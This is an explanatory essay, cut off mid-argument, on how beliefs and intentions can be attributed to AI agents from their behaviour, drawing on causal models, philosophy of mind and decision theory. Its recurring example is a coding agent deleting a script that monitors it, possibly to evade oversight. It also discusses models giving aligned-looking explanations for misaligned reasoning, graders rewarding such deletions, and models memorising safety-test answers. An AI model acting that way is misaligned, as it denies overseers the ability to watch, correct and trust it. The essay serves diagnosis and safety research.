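# Inferring an AI agent's beliefs and intentions from observed behaviour

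## Beliefs, intentions and behaviour: the basic terms

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing its own steps. People tend to explain an agent's behaviour as they explain one another's, by saying what it believed, knew or was trying to do. The evidence for these explanations is mostly a record of the agent's actions, and the same action can have different motives. For example, a coding agent working on a company's software might delete a script that monitors the agent's actions. The log would contain the same command whether the agent deleted the script because it slowed the program down or so that nobody could see what the agent did next.

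The case comes from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post about investigating why a model acted as it did. The post argues that if the agent was trying to cut delay, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them will be enough. If the agent meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and its developer will need sturdier and more expensive safeguards. The two explanations also lead to different predictions. An agent trying to save time will delete other slow scripts, whatever their purpose, and leave a fast monitor alone. An agent avoiding scrutiny will delete even a fast monitor and mostly leave unrelated slow scripts alone. If the deletion allows some harm to occur, liability may also depend on what somebody knew or what risk they consciously took.

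Suspicion alone is a poor guide to which explanation is right. The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour by AI models for which investigators later found benign explanations, such as a model misreading its instructions. The cases were chosen to make this point, so they can't be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour is benign, but they do show that models sometimes do things that look bad without having a bad purpose.

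### Agents, behaviour and belief

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. This definition identifies AI agent products well enough, but it is less useful for deciding when a system's behaviour can be explained by reasons. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a test for that in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit meets this definition because it would change the price on learning that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly does not, because it would not adjust if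 the pipe were wider.

Their smallest worked example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the odds are swapped so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that knows of the swap goes left. The test works only on an agent that has learned of the change, because a mouse that hasn't would keep going right, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the cheese never mattered to it.

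A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater as before even if the heater were rewired to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues hold that in most systems that learn by trial and error, the training process adapts, but the finished policy is frozen and in general does not count as an agent.

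Behaviour is what an observer can record from outside the system. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) count as behaviour a system's decisions, the circumstances in which it made them and the rewards that followed. The coding agent's commands and the program's running time afterwards are behaviour in this sense, but the activity inside the model's network is not.

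Bellot and colleagues define a belief as a probability that follows from the agent's world model, which is its representation of what causes what. Saying that the coding agent believes the script is slow might mean, for example, that its choices fit a world model in which deleting the script has a 0.95 probability of speeding up the program. The definition doesn't require that number to be stored anywhere in the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether having a belief involves more than this.

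### Intention, side effects and knowledge

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines an intended outcome as one the agent acts in order to bring about, and illustrates this with a case of arson. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, which it does. He intends to burn the garage because that is his means of getting the money. The loss of the car is a side effect that he expects but does not intend. It played no part in his reasons, and he would have lit the same fire if the car had been parked on another street. Lawyers call this narrow notion direct intent. A wider notion, indirect intent, also covers the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends, so under it Bob intended to destroy the car as well.

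Intentions depend on beliefs, which makes both harder to infer from an act. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Nervous, he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by that act because he did not know who the pedestrian was. An observer with a full record of the crash and a confession of the plan could still wrongly conclude that he did.

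To know something, an agent must give it a high probability and be right for reasons other than luck. The innocent-looking explanation of the deleted script has two versions, depending on what the agent knew. Perhaps it wanted speed and did not realise that anyone relied on the script. Or perhaps it wanted speed, knew that reviewers relied on the script, and went ahead anyway, as Bob did with the car. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts only the first version as a mistake. It calls a system misaligned if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, even if it had no wish to escape oversight. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, saying that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and proceeds.

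### Language models as agents

A language model is a large network of numerical weights that continues a text. To make it an agent, engineers wrap it in a program that supplies a task and a set of tools, reads what the model writes, runs any commands it finds there and adds the results to the text. The model continues from that point, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Ward and colleagues argue that OpenAI's GPT-4 differs from a thermostat by Kenton and colleagues' standard, even though a model's weights usually stay fixed throughout this cycle. Their reason is that changing the prompt, the text that the model receives, changes what it does, and does so fairly sensibly over a wide range of tasks. This seems right, since a coding agent told that its script now runs on another machine may well change its plan. But experiments are needed to show whether the plan changes in the way that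 one steady set of goals would lead an observer to expect.

Developers shape the weights partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is an automatic process, such as a set of tests for code or a second model that marks the output. It scores results, so the reasons behind an attempt affect training only to the extent that they affect the score. Suppose a grader rewards programs for passing their tests and running fast, and deleting a monitoring script raises the score. Training then favours the deletion whether or not anything in the model represents oversight. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, state that a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically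 to one that pursues what its developers wanted, wherever the grader rewards what the developers wanted.

Many models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the coding agent had written that the script was adding delay to every call, and then deleted the script, that would support the speed explanation, though it is hard to say how strongly. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, and that the reasoning it writes often does not clearly correspond to its final action. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models can also act on misaligned reasoning and then produce explanations that appear aligned.

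In a companion post on diagnosing model behaviour, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model often added a warning to investors and endorsed many motives at once for doing so. Removing the ethically troubling material from the company's files cut the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, even though ethics was not the motive the model cited most often. After reviewing security incidents in 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed. A chain of thought is also behaviour, often the most informative part of it, and an explanation has to account for it along with the rest.

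### Seeing a value and setting it

Forecasting what an agent will do calls for some way of writing down what causes what. The standard one is the structural causal model: a set of variables, an equation for each that states how it depends on its direct causes, and chance terms for whatever the equations leave out. Take three variables, each with the value 1 or 0: air pressure A (high or low), a barometer's reading B (high or low) and the weather W (sunny or not). Suppose that they obey these rules:

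- A = 1 on half of all days, by chance.
- B = A.
- W = 1 with probability 0.9 when A = 1, and with probability 0.3 when A = 0.

Someone who sees a high barometer reading can infer high pressure, and so expect sun with probability 0.9, even though the barometer does not appear in the rule for the weather.

Now someone pushes the needle up by hand. This is an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines as overriding the equation for one variable while leaving the other equations unchanged. Here B = 1 replaces B = A, so the reading no longer carries any information about the pressure, and the chance of sun is the same as on any other day, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. In the usual notation, Pr(W = 1 | B = 1) is 0.9 and Pr(W = 1 | do(B = 1)) is 0.6, where "do" marks a value that somebody has set. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models*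 (2026) proves that the two quantities differ in the extreme case where both effects copy their common cause. Seeing one effect then makes the other certain, but setting it does not change the other's probability.

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a dog that cannot observe air pressure but can force a barometer's reading high by touching it. If the dog had only ever watched the barometer, its experience would fit two models equally well. In the first, hidden pressure drives both the reading and the weather. In the second, a high reading causes sunshine. Both models give the same predictions as long as nobody touches the barometer. When the dog forces the reading high, the probability of sun is 0.6 under the first model and 0.9 under the second. A dog that liked sunshine and believed the second model would keep touching the barometer.

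An account of an agent needs two causal models, one of the world and one of the world as the agent understands it. Bellot and colleagues see no reason in principle to expect the two to match. The agent's beliefs come from the second model. If an agent is 80% confident that decision d will lead to outcome y, then Pr(y | do(d)) = 0.8 in its own model, whatever the true probability is. An observer sees the agent's choices and their results, but not the model behind them.

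### New settings and two questions

A new setting is one in which some cause has changed. For Bellot and colleagues, this means a change in either a variable's equation or the probabilities of its chance term. A jammed needle changes the equation for B, while moving the barometer to a region where pressure is high on nine days in ten changes the probabilities of the chance term for A. An intervention is the special case in which a constant replaces the equation. A rare day is not a new setting if the equations and probabilities have stayed the same.

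Given a record of an agent's behaviour, researchers can ask which beliefs and intentions fit the record, and whether those that fit all predict the same next action. They can seldom check the answer to the first question directly. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the post on the deleted script, has no direct access to the reasons for a model's actions, so it relies on agreement between independent experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also lacks this access, and judges an explanation by whether it helps to predict what the model does when someone edits the input.

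The agent could have deleted the script for speed or for secrecy, because the deletion both shortened the program's running time and kept reviewers from seeing what the agent did. If an engineer restores the script on a separate machine, where it doesn't slow the program, and the agent knows this, only an agent that wanted secrecy still has a reason to delete it. If the restored script instead runs on the old machine at half its former speed, both explanations predict another deletion. The engineer can then lock the file without knowing which explanation is true, but a court still couldn't decide whether anyone knowingly disabled a safeguard.

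## What makes an attribution of belief true

An engineer reviewing the deletion might say the coding agent knew that reviewers relied on the script. Whether this is true depends on what it takes for a system to know or believe something. Philosophers have mostly debated that question about people, though one of their examples is a vending machine.

### A coin machine in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the "two-bitser", a device in a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the device into a physical state, Q. Some metal slugs also put it into Q, and those cases count as mistakes only because the people who made and use the device want it to detect quarters.

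Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has a different design from the US quarter but the same weight, size and metal. (American mints struck the balboas of 1966 to 1984 from quarter stock, and standard vending machines can't distinguish them from quarters.) Either coin puts the machine into the same physical state. In the United States that state meant, roughly, "US quarter here now", and accepting a balboa was a mistake. If Panama's Pepsi franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, Dennett holds that the state means "quarter-balboa here now" (which he calls QB) from the first coin on, and accepting a US quarter is now the mistake. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing, and the new meaning begins when somebody puts the machine to its new use.

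Neither a full record of the coins that went in nor a wiring diagram would settle whether the device was in Q or QB, because that depends on what somebody chose the device for. Jerry Fodor, John Searle and other philosophers can accept this about machines, because they think a machine's states have only the meanings that people give them. But they think a person's thoughts have definite meanings whether or not anyone can discover them. Dennett disagrees. He argues that natural selection gave our inner states their functions, much as the franchise gave the device its function, and that where two accounts of a function both have good support, there is no further fact about which is right. For example, when a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye might be wrongly signalling a fly or correctly signalling a dark moving spot.

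### Belief as a pattern that predicts

Dennett's theory of belief, set out in *True Believers* (1981), starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physics. The second is to assume that it will do what its designer meant it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett claims that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable in this third way. A system believes something if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour and that belief is part of the interpretation that predicts best.

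One objection is that a lectern would then have beliefs, since it stays where it is, as it would if it wanted to be there. Dennett answers that this attribution adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move. Attributing beliefs and desires to people adds enormous predictive power. Someone who overhears Mrs. Gardner on the telephone, asking the caller to pick up wine because the boss is coming to dinner, can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian physicist could reach the same prediction by tracking particles, but would have to calculate every turn and near miss on the way, and would miss that the car would still have arrived if it had taken any of many other routes. Dennett regards that pattern as an objective feature of the world, even though only someone who attributes beliefs and desires can see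 it.

Dennett also explains why the two-bitser's state is so easy to reinterpret. A simple thermostat could instead control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its states to temperature. Each addition, such as a camera that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography or the job of buying fuel, leaves fewer other jobs it could do. With enough such connections, only one interpretation remains practical.

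On this view, an attribution can be true even if the available record doesn't show it. How the coding agent would act if the script ran on a separate machine helps make either the speed or the secrecy explanation true, even if nobody runs that test. If two interpretations predicted behaviour about equally well in every situation, Dennett would say there is no fact about which is correct.

### Interpreting a stranger

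The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker whose language they do not know. Suppose the speaker shouts "Ionlay!" as a lion walks past. The word might mean "lion" and the speaker has noticed the lion, or it might mean "zebra" and the speaker has mistaken the lion for one. The interpreter needs to know the meaning to identify the belief, and the belief to identify the meaning, so *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that a theory has to work out both together. To do this, Davidson uses the principle of charity, which favours interpretations on which the speaker is mostly right and reasonable by the interpreter's own standards.

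Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed a broader problem. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, inside and out, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis was not asking how an investigator could find this out in practice. He proposed six constraints on a correct answer:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants roughly what we would have believed and wanted with his evidence and training.
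- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Of the options open to him, he takes one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable he thinks each one is.
- Truthfulness: Karl's attitudes to speech fit a convention of telling the truth. For example, he wants not to shout "Ionlay!" unless there is a lion.
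- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: unless Karl has a reason to deceive, what he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, from Karl's evidence and all of his behaviour, and only then the meanings of his words. In the first step, speech is just one more kind of behaviour to explain, like the coding agent's chain of thought.

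Charity applies to what an agent knew. Dennett gives the example of a man who watches someone load a gun and then says he didn't know it was loaded. Hardly anyone would believe him, because we assume that people learn the relevant facts in front of them. By the same reasoning, if the coding agent had opened a file explaining that reviewers relied on the script, an interpreter should presume that it knew they did. But a model can have a sentence in its input and make no use of it, so the strength of the presumption should depend on how reliably that particular model uses what it reads, which engineers can measure.

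Lewis accepted that Karl's attitudes might sometimes be indeterminate because no interpretation fits every constraint well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, but he did not believe that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would only show that we had not found all the constraints. He called this a credo and gave no argument for it. It is harder to accept where choices are the only evidence, because formal proofs show that the same choices can fit several sets of beliefs and goals.

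### Whether the machinery matters

The simplest theory that ties belief to behaviour is dispositional. On this theory, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to act as if it were. But no belief or desire leads to action by itself. As Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), someone who wants an ice cream cone will take the one on offer only if he knows what it is and doesn't mind owing a favour. Dennett and Lewis avoid this problem by attributing beliefs and desires together, a position often called interpretationism.

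According to representational theories, such as those of Fodor and Fred Dretske, a system believes that it is raining only if it has an internal state that represents rain and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. Dennett compares the realist version of this idea to asking whether someone has a virus. Outsiders can make good guesses from the symptoms, but whether the person has the virus depends on what is inside their body.

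Block's test case is a machine that behaves the right way but lacks suitable internal processes. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that can be typed within an hour and in which one side always makes sense. The machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far, until the hour is up. If the programmers chose replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, the machine would converse as well as she does. But Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand.

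Block used the example against a definition of intelligence, but it also applies to belief. The best way to predict the machine's next line is to attribute Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it, including her beliefs about her nephew. Yet the machine has no nephew, and it is hard to see how looking up a line on a tape could amount to having beliefs about one.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious difference in behaviour is that the machine can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished. Block's answer is that an intelligent person on a desert island couldn't either. He adds that a similar list of sights, sounds and movements could in principle run a whole robot.

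Interpretationists have a better reply, based on the size of the list. On figures that Block himself takes up, an hour's conversation allows about 10<sup>1500</sup> strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Dennett points out that a brain copes with a comparably vast number of possibilities while staying compact and quick, and infers that it must represent things in some efficient and general way. If so, any system that could really exist, and whose behaviour we can predict from the intentional stance across a wide enough range, will have rich internal machinery.

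That reply succeeds as a point about evidence, but it does not show that predictability is all there is to belief. Block's argument requires only that his machine be logically possible, and the reply treats good predictions as a sign of something else. Dennett can answer that an internal state counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour, but that role is already a fact about the machinery. Lewis has less to defend. The physical facts he appeals to include facts about Karl's insides, and Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, identifies beliefs with physical states that typically play a certain causal role. He could say that nothing on the machine's tape plays that role.

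The size argument also applies only to complete lists. A list that covers one narrow test is easy to build, and a model that has memorised the answers to a safety test is a Block machine for that test. An observer can rule this out only by trying inputs that the model could not have stored.

### Beliefs in language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. The researchers excluded all games with one particular opening move, out of four possible, and the model did as well in those games as in others. They could work out what was on each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. As Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025),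 changing the activity for a black tile into the activity for a white one led the model to make moves that suited a white tile. A memorised list of the training games would not have covered the missing opening, so these results are good evidence that the model represents the board.

Beliefs also have to guide action in a stable way, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for this inconclusive. Their main worry, which the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and others have raised, is that a slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. No single set of beliefs and desires would then predict its behaviour well. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote yesterday. They also suggest that one steady goal, such as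 pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour. That idea risks the same problem as the lectern example, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody. To explain anything, it has to predict which answers a model will give.

Another objection, which Goldstein and Levinstein develop from work by the philosopher Grace Helton, is that a state counts as a belief only if it can change in response to strong contrary evidence. A model's weights do not change after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust to new information within a conversation, so a model could have beliefs that last as long as the conversation does.

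Shanahan has also argued against describing current language models as having beliefs or knowledge. Chalmers agrees that such words carry many associations from the human case, and suggests talking instead of a system's "models", "goals" and "probabilities", which even a thermostat can have in a modest sense. Bellot and colleagues' definition of belief takes a similar approach. It avoids the dispute about minds, but anyone who says that the coding agent assigned a high probability to a statement still has to show that it did.

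Chalmers would like to settle such claims with a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the move. The log has to contain whole attitudes, because knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model doesn't show whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the full sentence still wouldn't show whether it was a goal, a belief or a supposition. In 2025 Chalmers knew of no broad and reliable way to produce such a log, and detectors that read a model's internal activity cover only part of it. Even a perfect reading of the internals might not be enough, because the two-bitser has the same insides in both countries, so Chalmers also lets the interpreter use facts about a system's surroundings.

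### One model, many characters

A novelist asks a chatbot to speak as a sea captain who thinks the Earth is flat, while the same model plans a flight over the North Pole for someone else. Attributing a belief that the Earth is flat best predicts the captain's next line, but attributing the opposite belief best predicts the flight plan. On the role-play view, which Shanahan has defended, a chatbot's statements about itself belong to a character that the model is playing. On this view, the captain's "I believe" is no better evidence of the model's beliefs than an actor's lines are of the actor's.

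*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that no single mind in the model is responsible for a character's behaviour, whereas the comparison with an actor suggests that someone with their own beliefs is playing the character. The paper cites early evidence that, outside the usual dialogue between user and assistant, models with chat training behave much like models without it and produce strings of data that make no psychological sense. It also discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's proposal that the character exists only as a simulation in the user's mind. That would explain why users see a person in the text, but it does less to explain why the captain's supposed beliefs predict what the model will write next, including lines that the user did not expect.

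The same work proposes judging claims about a character's mind by how accurate, manageable and robust their predictions are compared with the alternatives, while assuming no more minds than necessary. This is close to Dennett's test, and the answer can vary from case to case. The captain's belief in a flat Earth may predict a hundred lines of dialogue and nothing else. If a belief about the reviewers predicts a model's actions under every prompt and in every role, it makes more sense to attribute that belief to the model.

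Lewis discusses a related problem with a defective calculator. In a working Texas Instruments 58C, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is stored in register 17. Lewis holds that the state means the same in a faulty 58C where it no longer has its usual effects, because we interpret the individual by its kind. He admits that a thing's attitudes may be indeterminate when it's unclear which kind it belongs to. A conversation with a chatbot belongs to several kinds at once. It is one of many conversations with that model, one of many with the model's usual assistant character, and perhaps one of a few with the captain.

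An engineer who says that "the agent" knew about the reviewers has to specify whether the claim is about the agent in that one session or about the model. If it is about the agent in that session, evidence of what the session contained and how the agent responded may be enough. If it is about the model, the engineer has to change the prompt and the role and check whether the model still acts on the same knowledge. In both cases the actions have real effects, since even a character played by the model can delete real files if it has access to a company's computers.

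## Choices that fit several beliefs and goals

When choices are the only evidence, it is easy to construct two quite different interpretations of a person that both fit perfectly, although Lewis doubted that such pairs were possible. Economists faced this problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. AI researchers faced a harder version when they tried to infer the goals of agents that make mistakes.

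### How bets can measure beliefs

Someone who will pay up to 7 dollars for a ticket that returns 10 dollars if it rains seems to give rain a probability of 0.7, assuming the tenth dollar matters to them as much as the first. If it doesn't, an observer can't infer their beliefs from their gambles without knowing how they value money, or infer how they value money without knowing their beliefs.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a way out of this circle in his essay *Truth and Probability*. His method relies on what he called ethically neutral propositions, which are statements that the agent does not care about for their own sake, such as how a particular coin lands. It has three steps:

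1. Find a fair coin. Suppose a woman prefers dinner to nothing, but doesn't mind whether she gets the dinner on heads or on tails. She must give heads a probability of 1/2.
2. Use the coin to measure values. If she is indifferent between a sandwich for certain and dinner on heads, the sandwich is worth half as much to her as the dinner. More comparisons of this kind fill in the scale.
3. Use the scale to measure other beliefs. Suppose she values an apple at a quarter of a dinner, and is indifferent between the apple and a ticket that gives her dinner if it rains. Her probability for rain is then 1/4.

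In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott calls Ramsey's axioms somewhat incomplete and proves a new theorem that doesn't need ethically neutral propositions. Leonard Savage published a full system in 1954. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts, earlier theorems had either used money as the measure of value to derive probabilities, or taken probabilities as given to derive values. Savage derived both from preferences alone. If an agent would rather have a prize depend on event E than on event F, it treats E as more likely. The axioms require such preferences to be consistent, so the agent can't, for example, switch to F when the prize changes. Comparisons with finely divided events turn this ranking into numerical probabilities, and the agent's choices among gambles then fix its utilities.

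An agent that obeys Savage's axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. This doesn't prove that the probabilities in the theorem are the agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges that some other formula might describe how the agent actually decides, but suggests that beliefs and desires in the form of probabilities and utilities still best explain its choices. Even if that is right, an observer has to work out which beliefs and desires the agent has. Measuring the woman's belief about rain, for example, relied on the assumption that dinner is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one.

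### When money is worth more if the event happens

Suppose an AI agent runs a shop's website. It is indifferent between getting 10 dollars if traffic is heavy tomorrow and a 0.7 chance of getting 10 dollars, decided by a wheel that has nothing to do with traffic. The agent seems to assign heavy traffic a probability of 0.7.

But perhaps the agent can spend the money on extra servers, which makes it worth twice as much on a busy day. Let p be the agent's probability for E, and let 10 dollars be worth 1 on a quiet day and 2 on a busy one. The bet on traffic is then worth 2p. The wheel pays out on 70% of days of either kind, so the bet on the wheel is worth 0.7 × (2p + (1 − p)), or 0.7 × (1 + p). Indifference means that the two are equal:

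2p = 0.7 + 0.7p, so p = 7/13, or about 0.54.

If money is worth k times as much on a busy day, the choice shows only that the odds on E multiplied by k equal 7/3. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) shows with a short formula that more bets on the traffic can't separate the odds from k. If we swap the agent's probabilities for any others that rule nothing out, and multiply the utilities in each state of the world by that state's old probability divided by its new one, the two changes cancel exactly. For the website agent, if the new probabilities are 7/13 for a busy day and 6/13 for a quiet one, the value of 10 dollars becomes 1.3 on a busy day and 0.65 on a quiet one. Since 7/13 × 1.3 = 0.7 and 6/13 × 0.65 = 0.3, every possible bet on the traffic has the same expected utility as before.

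Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and the mathematician Robert Aumann raised it in letters to Savage. Savage agreed it was serious but was willing to accept it until someone found a better approach. In Tsakas's version of their example, a man is paralysed by an illness and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. Her indifference fits a belief that he has a 90% chance of recovery if money is worth the same to her either way, but it also fits a belief that he has only a 10% chance if money would be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered.

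A factor of 81 is hard to believe, so an observer might assume that money would be worth only one to three times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. The observer can then conclude that she puts the probability of his recovery between 75% and 90%. The width of this probability range depends entirely on the assumption, because her insurance choices give no evidence for or against it.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, argues that people want to know an agent's beliefs for reasons other than predicting its bets. This is a reply to theorists who have held that it doesn't matter which fitting pair of beliefs and utilities is correct, because all of them predict the same bets. An investor asks what a property expert believes about house prices in order to make an investment, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house. The website's owner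 might likewise use the agent's forecast to decide how many staff to call in.

The pairs would also lead to different choices if the hosting company made extra servers free. If the agent had valued money equally on all days and put the probability at 0.7, it would still be indifferent between the two bets, whereas if it had valued money for the servers it could buy and put the probability at 0.54, it would now prefer the wheel.

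Tsakas's solution is to ask about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got. She can therefore bet on which treatment he got, with each bet settled only if he recovers or only if he doesn't. These bets reveal her beliefs about the treatment without interference from her hopes.

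Say she thinks it 80% likely that he got the drug if he recovers, and 40% likely if he doesn't. These average out to the known 50% chance that he got the drug only if she gives recovery a probability of 25%. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Since he has a 0.5 chance of getting the placebo, her probability that he recovers if he gets it is 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%.

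Something similar might work for the website agent. Its owner could tell it that a forecaster predicts heavy traffic but has a 50% chance of being a fraud who guesses at random, and then offer it bets on whether the forecaster is a fraud. But the agent would have to believe the 50% and, once the traffic was known, have no stake in whether the forecaster was honest. An observer can't verify either condition from the agent's choices. The method still relies on assumptions, but they are easier to defend than the doubtful one they replace.

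### Agents that make mistakes

So far the agent has always chosen what was best given its beliefs and goals. Inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, began with roughly the same assumption. These methods take a policy and search for a reward function that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the first methods looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

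Bayesian inverse planning extends the idea to beliefs. An observer lists possible combinations of beliefs and desires, works out how likely each one is to make a sensible planner act as the agent did, and raises the probability of those that fit. If a student walks past an open café, sees that a second one round the corner is closed, and comes back, the best explanation is that she preferred the second and didn't know it was shut. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2000) describes a method of this general kind. It assumes that the agent is rational and that everyone starts with the same probabilities, so beliefs differ only because people have observed different things.

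Real agents slip, so researchers usually allow for noise. They assume that the chance of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β is a rationality factor. With two options, this gives:

Pr(left) / Pr(right) = exp(β × (value of left − value of right))

If β is zero, the agent chooses at random. If β is large, it nearly always takes the better option, and if β is negative, it favours the worse one.

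Suppose an agent goes left 90% of the time. It is then 9 times as likely to go left as right, so β times the difference in value must be ln 9, or about 2.2. More trials with the same two options cannot separate β from the difference in value. The table gives four agents that fit this behaviour. The last column shows what each would do if the right-hand option also included something the agent values at 1.

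| Rationality factor β | Value of left minus value of right | Chance of going left | Chance of going left after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 90% | 85% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 90% | 77% |
| 2.2 | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| −1 | −2.2 | 90% | 96% |

The agent in the bottom row prefers right but systematically makes the wrong choice. For example, a coding agent might misread an option in a command and keep deleting files that it means to archive. An observer who watched only its choices could easily conclude that it wanted to delete the files.

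The experiment in the last column would expose the error only if the observer knows the agent values the addition. If the error-prone agent dislikes the addition as much as the competent agent with β = 1 likes it, both will go left 77% of the time. Reversing all of an agent's values and the sign of β always leaves its behaviour unchanged.

Researchers who use this formula normally assume that β is positive, which rules out the bottom row. They still have trouble inferring the goals of agents whose mistakes follow a pattern. If someone means to save money but overspends every month, a method that treats all mistakes as random will assign a higher and higher probability to their not wanting savings. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that shows how such biases can lead to wrong inferences.

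### Every goal fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what behaviour reveals about goals if the observer assumes nothing about how well the agent pursues them. They describe an agent as a pair made up of a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the agent's full policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, which is the best evidence behaviour could provide. A pair fits if p, given R, produces exactly that policy.

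Every reward function fits every policy under some planner. The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Watching the agent for longer or in more environments can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows everything the agent would do.

This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Whatever a helper does, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes the helper's regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

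An explanation in which the planner ignores its goals seems contrived, and scientists normally dismiss such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's other main result is that this preference does not select the true pair of planner and goals. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

1. Any pair that fits contains the policy, since a program can recover the policy by giving R to p. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
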